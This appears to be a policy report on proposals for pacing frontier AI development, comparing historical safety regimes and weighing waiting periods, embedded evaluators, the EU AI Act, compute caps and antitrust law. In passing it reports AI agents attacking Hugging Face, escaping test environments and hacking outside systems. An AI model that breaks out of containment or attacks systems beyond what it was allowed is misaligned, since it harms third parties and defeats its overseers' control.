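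Aviation had most of what an industry needs to learn from its mistakes. When two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, each crash did limited damage, investigators could trace the cause, and regulators eventually grounded every 737 MAX until Boeing fixed the fault. But the first crash was a clear warning, and regulators let the other planes keep flying for more than four months while Boeing worked on new software, until the second crash.

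### Nuclear power

Restraint can also cause deaths. Governments tightened the rules for nuclear power stations after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and some governments closed reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Power companies and reactor builders were competing to sell electricity and equipment, not racing for a single prize. Regulators could easily enforce the limits because power stations are impossible to hide.

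Critics argue that limits on nuclear power led countries to burn more coal and gas, which kill people through air pollution even without accidents. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. In a study first circulated in 2019, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's phase-out of nuclear power was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal replaced much of the lost electricity.

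These estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Germany could have closed its coal plants first, and the nuclear phase-out may have strengthened support for wind and solar power. Safety rules are only one reason that few countries built many reactors after the 1980s. Construction also ran over budget, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected. The nuclear industry achieved its good safety record under strict rules, so that record can't prove the rules were unnecessary.

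The effect of limiting AI depends largely on what people would use instead. If a limit on frontier developers led people to keep using last year's models, they would lose the benefits of better ones. If it sent them to a less careful developer that the limit did not cover, it could increase the danger, much as closing a reactor does when coal replaces it. But the argument for accepting a small risk from nuclear power is weaker for a technology that might cause human extinction, because even a serious reactor accident leaves most of the world unharmed.

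### When rivals keep to a limit

Five conditions seem to have made limits easier to keep: few actors, visible activity, scarce inputs, little to gain from cheating, and a fear shared by rivals. The table roughly rates the agreements on gene splicing and weapons on each condition.

| Limit | Few actors? | Visible? | Scarce inputs? | Little to gain by cheating? | Shared fear? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
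| Halt to some gene splicing, 1974–75 | Fairly few | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Held |
| Gene-splicing rules from 1976 | More | Partly | Grants and secure laboratories | Less so | Partly | Mostly held |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not enough | Never adopted |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Held among the main signatories |
| Missile limits, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly held |
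| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | No | No | No | No | Partly | Secretly broken |

Six agreements are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since the test ban met nearly all the conditions and the ban on biological weapons met almost none. The Baruch Plan is more informative. It failed even though it involved two main rivals and a scarce material, uranium, because both rivals wanted the bomb too much to agree.

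AI partly meets the condition that there are few actors. About ten developers work at scale, and the strongest are in the United States and China. That is more than the three countries that negotiated the test ban, but few enough for their leaders to meet in one room. The number could grow quickly if today's frontier capabilities become cheap, or if companies keep releasing strong open-weight models. The test ban did some good even without France and China, but those two countries could not use other countries' bombs, whereas a developer outside an AI agreement can download an open-weight model and build on it.

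Large data centres are about as visible as missile silos, because satellites can photograph their huge buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But a photograph doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, an inspector would need access to the site or trustworthy records of what the chips had done. A copy of a frontier model is much harder to find, because its parameters fit on a few hard drives. Limits on large training runs could therefore work somewhat like the missile agreement, while a ban on possessing a dangerous model would be closer to the agreement on biological weapons.

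Even a developer may not see everything its own systems do. After the attack on Hugging Face peaked, OpenAI took about a week to link it to OpenAI's own agents. A company could therefore break a limit on what its AI does without anyone there deciding to cheat.

The scarcest input is advanced chips. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing them. Governments can therefore count and withhold chips, as Baruch's international authority would have done with uranium. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, credits American controls on chip exports with much of the country's lead over China, and wants democracies to coordinate such controls. However, millions of AI chips already exist, and better methods let developers do more with each one.

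AI may differ most from the successful cases in how much a developer could gain by cheating. A country that secretly broke the test ban would have gained little, because it could legally test underground. A developer that secretly broke a limit on training might gain a lead that recursive self-improvement then made permanent. Cheating would bring smaller gains if the limit left developers free to sell and improve their existing models, or if it restricted only the most dangerous kinds of research. Like the test ban, such a limit would be easier to comply with but would allow more of the competition to continue.

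Fallout had frightened people in the countries that were testing the bombs. Both superpowers also worried about who would get nuclear weapons next, the American government mostly about China and the Soviet government mostly about West Germany. In AI, the leaders who endorsed pacing in September 2026 share some fear of an accident, but they don't agree on how likely one is. Governments may fear losing to each other more than they fear an accident. A *Financial Times* column from June, republished in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, reports the historian Niall Ferguson's view that the American government has not controlled the race between its companies largely because it is in a race with China. The columnist wants the two countries to agree on a treaty but expects the attempt to fail. Whether they could verify each other's promises is a separate problem.

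### Is AI a normal technology?

All these comparisons could be misleading if AI does not become dangerous suddenly. In *The Boring Truth About AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), the economist Amar Bhidé argues that AI has less in common with nuclear weapons than with telephones or vaccines. He writes that such technologies develop gradually, as huge numbers of people discover and solve problems. In his view, no central authority could direct this process, and courts and other institutions adapt to the harms case by case. He also thinks Schumpeter's phrase "gales of creative destruction" exaggerates how suddenly new technologies arrive.

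Bhidé is right that AI, unlike a bomb, has many ordinary uses. No business depended on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so banning them took almost nothing away from the public. Two technologies can be equally dangerous and still need very different controls, so the *Financial Times* columnist's defense of the nuclear comparison, that AI could also do great harm, does not show that AI should be controlled in the same way.

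An ordinary technology can still be regulated. Bhidé's own examples include aircraft and vaccines, which companies cannot sell until a regulator approves them. If AI belongs in that group, the 737 MAX, whose regulator left too much to the company it was supposed to check, is a more relevant warning than the atomic bomb.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could transform society, but they consider it "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They see AI as a tool and reject the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species.

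Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, explains the three stages behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Invention produces a new method, such as a better language model. Innovation turns it into a useful product, such as a tool for legal research. Diffusion happens when law firms everywhere adopt the tool and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that generative AI had mostly produced inventions so far, with some innovation and little diffusion. In slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan noted a "big gap between models and products". According to a course page from Aalborg University, they conclude that AI's effects will take decades to unfold and that existing institutions can keep people in control.

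This argument allows for fast invention, so rapid progress in AI models does not refute it. Amodei says that in four years, models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the software at the big AI companies. That is a problem for the argument mainly because the models were also adopted quickly, and a whole profession in one industry changed how it worked within a few years. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so other businesses are adopting AI quickly too.

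Programming may be an unusually easy case, because programmers can test code and discard what fails. Hospitals and courts have more to lose from mistakes and more rules to follow. Spending on AI is also a poor measure of how much work has changed, since a company can pay for a tool its staff hardly use. The prediction of slow change has done badly for software but could still be right for much of the economy.

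However, the race between developers doesn't depend on the rest of the economy. If AI speeds up AI research, a few thousand people at a few companies are enough to start recursive self-improvement. Lawyers and doctors could still be learning to use one model when developers are several generations ahead.

Some of the worst harms can also occur before a technology is widely adopted. OpenAI never released the prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so the harm came at the invention stage. Amodei also cites his own company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, as proof that frontier models now pose real risks to computer security. A criminal can attack thousands of organisations with one copy of a capable model, but each organisation has to install its own defences. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt new technology slowly, many will be slow to protect themselves,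 and fast invention will be more dangerous.

Their view is more accurate about how institutions respond. Hugging Face contained the July attack, outside investigators explained it within weeks, and OpenAI changed its methods. None of this required a new kind of government. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against changing one's mind about the future of AI because of one product. They were writing about people who came to agree with them after GPT-5 disappointed, but the same caution applies to anyone who became convinced of catastrophe because of a single incident. In May 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) still treated whether AI is a normal technology as the fundamental question.

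Amodei thinks AI is at present best compared with cars, aircraft or drugs, and wants tests modelled partly on aviation safety. But he expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon, and he would then want stricter rules. His company sells AI, which is a reason for some scepticism about his account of its power, but also gives him a reason to prefer light rules.

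If he is right, governments may not have time to wait for the change and then start negotiating. Berg's committee needed three months to agree on and publish its call for a halt, and that halt was small and voluntary. The missile talks took two and a half years, and the nuclear test talks nearly five. Frontier developers have recently replaced their best models within months, so a treaty that took as long as the test ban would have to cover systems many generations newer than those negotiators had seen when they began.

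## What forms of restraint have been proposed or adopted?

No law in force limits how fast a developer may make its AI models more capable. Since July 2026, AI companies, their employees and the White House have proposed smaller measures that don't need a treaty, and the European Union has gained powers to inspect and fine developers. Most of these measures are checks on what a company has built. A few would slow a company's development, but that doesn't always reduce its incentive to hurry.

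### Limits on speed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published the first well-known call for a pause in March 2023. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter offered companies nothing in return for stopping first, but it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed. No frontier developer stopped and no government intervened. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced his own AI company that July.

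In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, people in the AI industry asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, which did not commit them to any action.

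In September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. Each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help with this because antitrust law hinders such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

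Amodei's November essay turned part of this plan into an outline for an American law, which would contain at least five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee.
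- Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successors.
- The government could block the training or use of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. In the meantime, the developer could study the new model or use it for other work. Research would continue with the previous model's help, so each wait would cost less time than it lasted. Roughly,

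delay = wait × (1 − 1/k)

where k is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the new model would double the speed of research, a 60-day wait sets the developer back 30 days. If it would make research only 20% faster, the wait costs 10 days. The delays add up as one model follows another.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland, whose organisation built the model, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the same model, so their agreement adds little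 confidence, and Lifland stresses that his figures are very uncertain. But even if the true delays were twice as long, they would be shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

Lifland also assumes that every small improvement would trigger the wait, which he acknowledges is generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If that meant a 20% higher score on some test, a developer could build two models in a row that each scored 15% higher than the one before, gain 32% in total and never wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

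Anthropic has begun to follow a shorter version of the rule. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, and may lengthen the wait later. The newspaper attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90 to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model until January. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. However, his estimate doesn't include the postponement's security benefits, as it helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

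### Does AI already speed up its own development?

If new models did nothing to speed up research, k would be 1 and a waiting period would delay nothing. Google DeepMind's statements on whether models speed up research are hard to reconcile. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that researchers and models were building the next version together and that the company was starting on the loop of recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

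The accounts may conflict partly because each person was measuring something different. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Coding is also only one part of research. If a project takes 20 days of writing code and 80 days of running experiments and deciding what to try, AI that makes the coding five times faster only shortens the project from 100 days to 84. An engineer could therefore truthfully report an enormous change even if the company as a whole saw a modest one.

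The audiences also differed. A safety report has to show whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, while an executive in an interview may want to impress investors. About six weeks is a short time for self-improvement to go from insignificant to a major factor, so different standards seem a more likely explanation than a sudden change at Google.

The evidence about Anthropic is better because outsiders have studied it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation by METR, which reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

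METR's estimate is imprecise. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. These figures compare Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, not one model with the next, but applying them to a single new model shows how much the uncertainty matters. A 60-day wait would delay research by about five days if the model made research 1.1 times as fast, and by 39 days if it made research 2.9 times as fast.

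People also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Most of the researchers interviewed for a report by the company Gladstone AI expected it to begin within three to 12 months, though Amodei and Brin say it has already started. Amodei describes a range that begins with using AI to write code that filters data, which developers have done for years. At the far end, a model would build its successor without human help or understanding, which he says AI cannot yet do. One advantage of a waiting period is that nobody has to decide exactly where AI is on this range now. Its burden on developers grows with how much AI helps them.

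### Checks on release and conduct

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of checks:

- Internal controls would monitor what models can do and how they behave, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
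- An internal team would check that the controls worked and that staff fixed any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would check the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board of directors would receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acted on them.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored its auditor would break a public promise, which could embarrass it and worry its customers, but no official could fine it or stop its training. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

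Embedded evaluators go further than occasional audits because they can watch work in progress. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

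According to its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI made agreements with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's work at Anthropic shows both the value and the weakness of this system. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders were able to publish a conclusion that might embarrass the company they were reviewing.

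METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This worry is sensible, since publishing ways to speed up research could make the race faster, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement as a result. Embedded evaluators also have no power to stop anything, so their findings matter only if managers, customers or governments act on them.

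The European Union can act on such findings. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). If a company took in $17 billion every quarter, as Anthropic did in its third, the largest fine would be about $2 billion. A fine that size would make most safety tests worth paying for, but perhaps would not persuade a company to give up its lead if it expected to gain much more by keeping it.

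The Act may also not cover some of the riskiest work. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after their agents escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research done before a product goes on sale. If they are right, the Commission could not punish a company for losing control of a dangerous model in a test, though it could punish the company for selling that model.

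The United States has no comparable federal law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about that much every eight minutes. The White House (2026) has proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which was still a proposal in July.

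Anthropic has been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety campaigners considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

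Amodei's outline from six weeks later is stricter on each of these points. Outside testers would need a licence, and the government could block a model's training or internal use, as well as its release, through an administrative process with clear rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. The outline is an essay rather than a draft law, so legislators would still have to define when a risk was unacceptable. Lifland supports the power to block but expects disputes because the science of measuring these risks is immature.

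### Computing power, liability and the prize

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that each developer may use for AI research. Suppose a company uses 600,000 chips for research and 400,000 to serve customers. Under a research cap of 200,000 chips, the company would have to move 400,000 chips from research to other uses. Even if AI systems could design experiments ten times as fast, the company would still have only 200,000 chips to run them on. Regulators would not have to judge whether each model was safe, but they would have to distinguish research from serving customers, and lower the cap as researchers found ways to do more with each chip.

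No country has such a cap. Existing laws use computing power only to decide which developers have extra duties, and developers above the thresholds may continue. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. Amodei supports three American bills about chips (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), but they are aimed at China's supply and would not cap research by American companies.

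Courts impose liability after someone suffers harm. Amodei wants to keep the American rule that a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and he does not think obeying a safety law should protect the company from such claims. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability alone is not enough.

A rule based on reasonable care could be weak in a race if courts treated whatever most developers did as reasonable. American courts can, however, find a common practice unreasonable. In 1932, an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. But no court could make a developer pay more than it has, and Tan's proposal that developers put up the money beforehand would help only if they could raise enough.

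A windfall clause is a developer's promise to give away part of any enormous profits, which reduces what it would gain by winning the race to develop AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Making the promise early costs little, because no company yet knows whether it will win. Suppose a developer pledges 1% of yearly profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of anything above that. It would pay nothing at today's profits, but $209 billion in a year when it earned $2 trillion.

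The developer would also keep almost 90% of the money, so a pledge of this size would hardly weaken its reason to race. Bova and colleagues found that a pledge of half clearly reduced the danger.

A company can easily drop such a promise, as OpenAI did. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before profits came near that level. A windfall clause would therefore need to be a contract that outsiders could enforce.

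### Which measures would weaken the race?

A measure weakens the race if it makes finishing first less valuable, or if it stops haste from helping a company finish first. A waiting period does neither very well. If one developer completes a model 60 days before its rival and both must wait 90 days to use their models, the first can still start 60 days earlier. The whole field moves more slowly, which gives safety researchers more time, but each company has almost as much reason to hurry as before.

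A power to block unsafe models would do more, provided developers expected the government to use it. A company that skipped three months of testing might then lose six months to a ban. This would remove the advantage of neglecting safety to save time, without penalizing speed in general.

| Measure | Who enforces it | In force in early December 2026? | Does it make hurrying pay less? |
|---|---|---|---|
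| Waiting period | An American agency, under Amodei's plan | Only Anthropic's voluntary 14 days | Hardly |
| Power to block unsafe models | The same | No | Yes, if hurrying means neglecting safety |
| White House Accord | Nobody | Yes, as a promise | No |
| Embedded evaluators | The companies, by agreement | At Anthropic and OpenAI | No |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes | Yes, if hurrying means breaking its rules |
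| Cap on computing power for research | Governments | No | Partly, since extra chips would bring no extra speed |
| Liability | Courts | Yes, under existing law | Yes, up to what the company can pay |
| Windfall clause | Courts, under a contract | No | Yes, if the pledge is large |

The accord and the evaluators only inspect the results of the race, but a later agreement could still depend on evaluators to check that each company keeps to it. The evaluators would need permission to publish their findings, which would reveal less than the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

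### A full halt, or no new limits

Some people consider all of these measures far too weak. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The 2023 letter had set a length in months rather than conditions for ending. Lifland and Senator Sanders both want a pause. Lifland would start it as soon as possible and follow it with talks with China on a longer slowdown.

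The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström also wants developers to stop. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait.

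The comparison fairly conveys how little the wait achieves, but it assumes that driving more slowly doesn't help anyone to see. Amodei's case for pacing is that researchers learn about the dangers by studying each new model. A full halt gives them more time with existing models but no stronger ones to study. Whether a halt is better than pacing depends on how much they can still learn from existing models, and on whether the next one could do irreversible harm before they understood it.

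The Trump administration wants no new limits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology. Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for self-policing on commercial grounds, saying that companies earn trust by being safe.

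The argument works when customers can see what a company is doing, but much of the danger arises in private. Basu notes that the *New York Times* reported, on the same day, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside evaluator with access to those warnings might have made them harder to ignore, but under the accord OpenAI's managers would still have decided what to do about them.

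## May competitors lawfully agree to slow down, and who would gain?

If every frontier developer agreed to slow down, none would have to fear falling behind. But the agreement might be illegal in the United States, because antitrust law forbids most deals in which rivals promise to produce less. Critics of the leading AI companies suspect that a slowdown would protect whoever is ahead.

### Why a joint slowdown resembles a cartel

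Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so American courts judge most agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", whatever the reasons for them. A court would apply the rule of reason to two bakeries that agree to share a delivery van, but an agreement to bake no more than 100 loaves a day each would be illegal even if the bakeries sincerely believed that people should eat less bread.

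The limit on loaves is an output restriction, which leaves customers to pay more or go without. A joint slowdown in AI is also an output restriction, since competitors would agree to develop or release less than they otherwise would. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could therefore condemn it per se. The court might not, because judges are sometimes reluctant to condemn a kind of arrangement they have never seen. The Supreme Court has also declined to condemn some agreements per se when a product could not exist without them, such as the rules that sports teams need to play each other. That exception would help AI developers less, because they can make models without agreeing to delay them.

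Whether a slowdown is lawful would depend largely on how the companies arranged it. In 2023, the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause work on any model that fails. Other developers would then pause work on similar models. Felstead (2025) assessed four versions of this plan in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

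| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | High, and perhaps illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that all the developers use | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

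A court might apply the rule of reason if an auditor ran objective tests. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, much as if the two had agreed directly to stop.

Felstead also points out that the features that make a pause effective would help prove an illegal agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, pacing can last if companies can see one another's progress and respond to cheating. A plaintiff could use the commitments, inspections and penalties that make this possible as evidence of what the companies had agreed. Even OpenAI's charter could create legal risk, because it promises that if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" that rival. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's agreement.

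Losing such a case would be expensive, because anyone who has lost money through an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss. If a slowdown made each of 10 million subscriptions worth $1 a month less for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. A court could make any one of the companies pay the whole sum. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. A company's lawyers might advise against an agreement even if they expected to defend it successfully, because the case would take years.

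### Can public safety justify it?

The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public.

The Court did not decide whether this was true. It held that judges applying the rule of reason may ask how an agreement affects competition, but not whether competition is desirable. The Court noted that cars, drugs, food and many other products can also cause serious harm, so exempting dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that wants an exemption must ask Congress. The Court repeated that advice in 2021, when college sports authorities asked for special treatment.

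The main argument for slowing AI is that competition makes developers reckless, which is very close to what the engineers argued. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the developers would have to rely mainly on the scale of the danger.

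The ruling is less of an obstacle to agreements that help customers choose. If developers used the same safety test, customers could compare models more easily, and competition might improve. An agreement to slow down would instead delay better models that customers might want.

### What rivals may do together

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the law already allows developers to do more joint safety work than the public debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Even without an agreement, each developer may lawfully slow down on its own, including when it hopes its rivals will follow.

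Developers may also lobby together. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers. AI companies could therefore jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of development, even though it would be legally risky for them to agree on a limit among themselves. The same legal protection covers companies that lobby for rules to keep out competitors.

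Joint safety research is usually lawful. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing accident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Discussions of prices or release dates are riskier, because rivals could use the information to compete less.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research more protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to such research, and if the companies have notified the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the subscription example, this would cut damages from $360 million to $120 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products. It would probably protect a joint laboratory for testing models, but not a joint delay in releasing them. Felstead suggests that Congress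 add a narrow exception for temporary pauses that respond to specific dangers and that outsiders can review.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer would be reassuring, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. Official guidelines don't prevent such lawsuits either. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. By July 2026 they were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Under the old guidelines, the agencies generally accepted joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. An agreement between all the leading developers might leave fewer than three such efforts outside it.

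The surest protection against antitrust liability is a statute or a valid government order, because a developer that stops when the law requires it has not conspired with anyone. Official encouragement is not enough. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld oil companies' convictions for fixing prices and held that even tacit approval from officials would not have protected them, so President Trump's support for a voluntary slowdown would not, by itself, make it legal.

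The Defense Production Act offers one formal route between encouraging companies to slow down and compelling them to. It lets the president authorise voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow an agreement a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020, the government used the Act to help medical suppliers coordinate during the Covid-19 pandemic. To use it to slow AI, the president would have to believe that a slowdown served national defence.

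### The European comparison

European law is stricter in its wording but allows more kinds of justification. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that limit "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. The case also suggests that rivals who jointly slow down a technology may be slowing down safety improvements.

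Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

In 2000, the Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement between almost all the companies selling washing machines in Europe. They had agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the better machines.

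AI developers could make a similar argument, that customers and everyone else would gain more from safer models than they would lose by waiting. It would be harder to prove that the restriction was indispensable, meaning that a milder agreement, such as shared safety tests, could not achieve the same result. The companies would also have to leave plenty of competition, perhaps by limiting only the most dangerous training and continuing to compete on price. The washing machine makers could point to figures for electricity use and pollution, but nobody can measure how much a month's delay reduces the risk from AI. European approval would not prevent a lawsuit in the United States.

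### The subscribers' lawsuit

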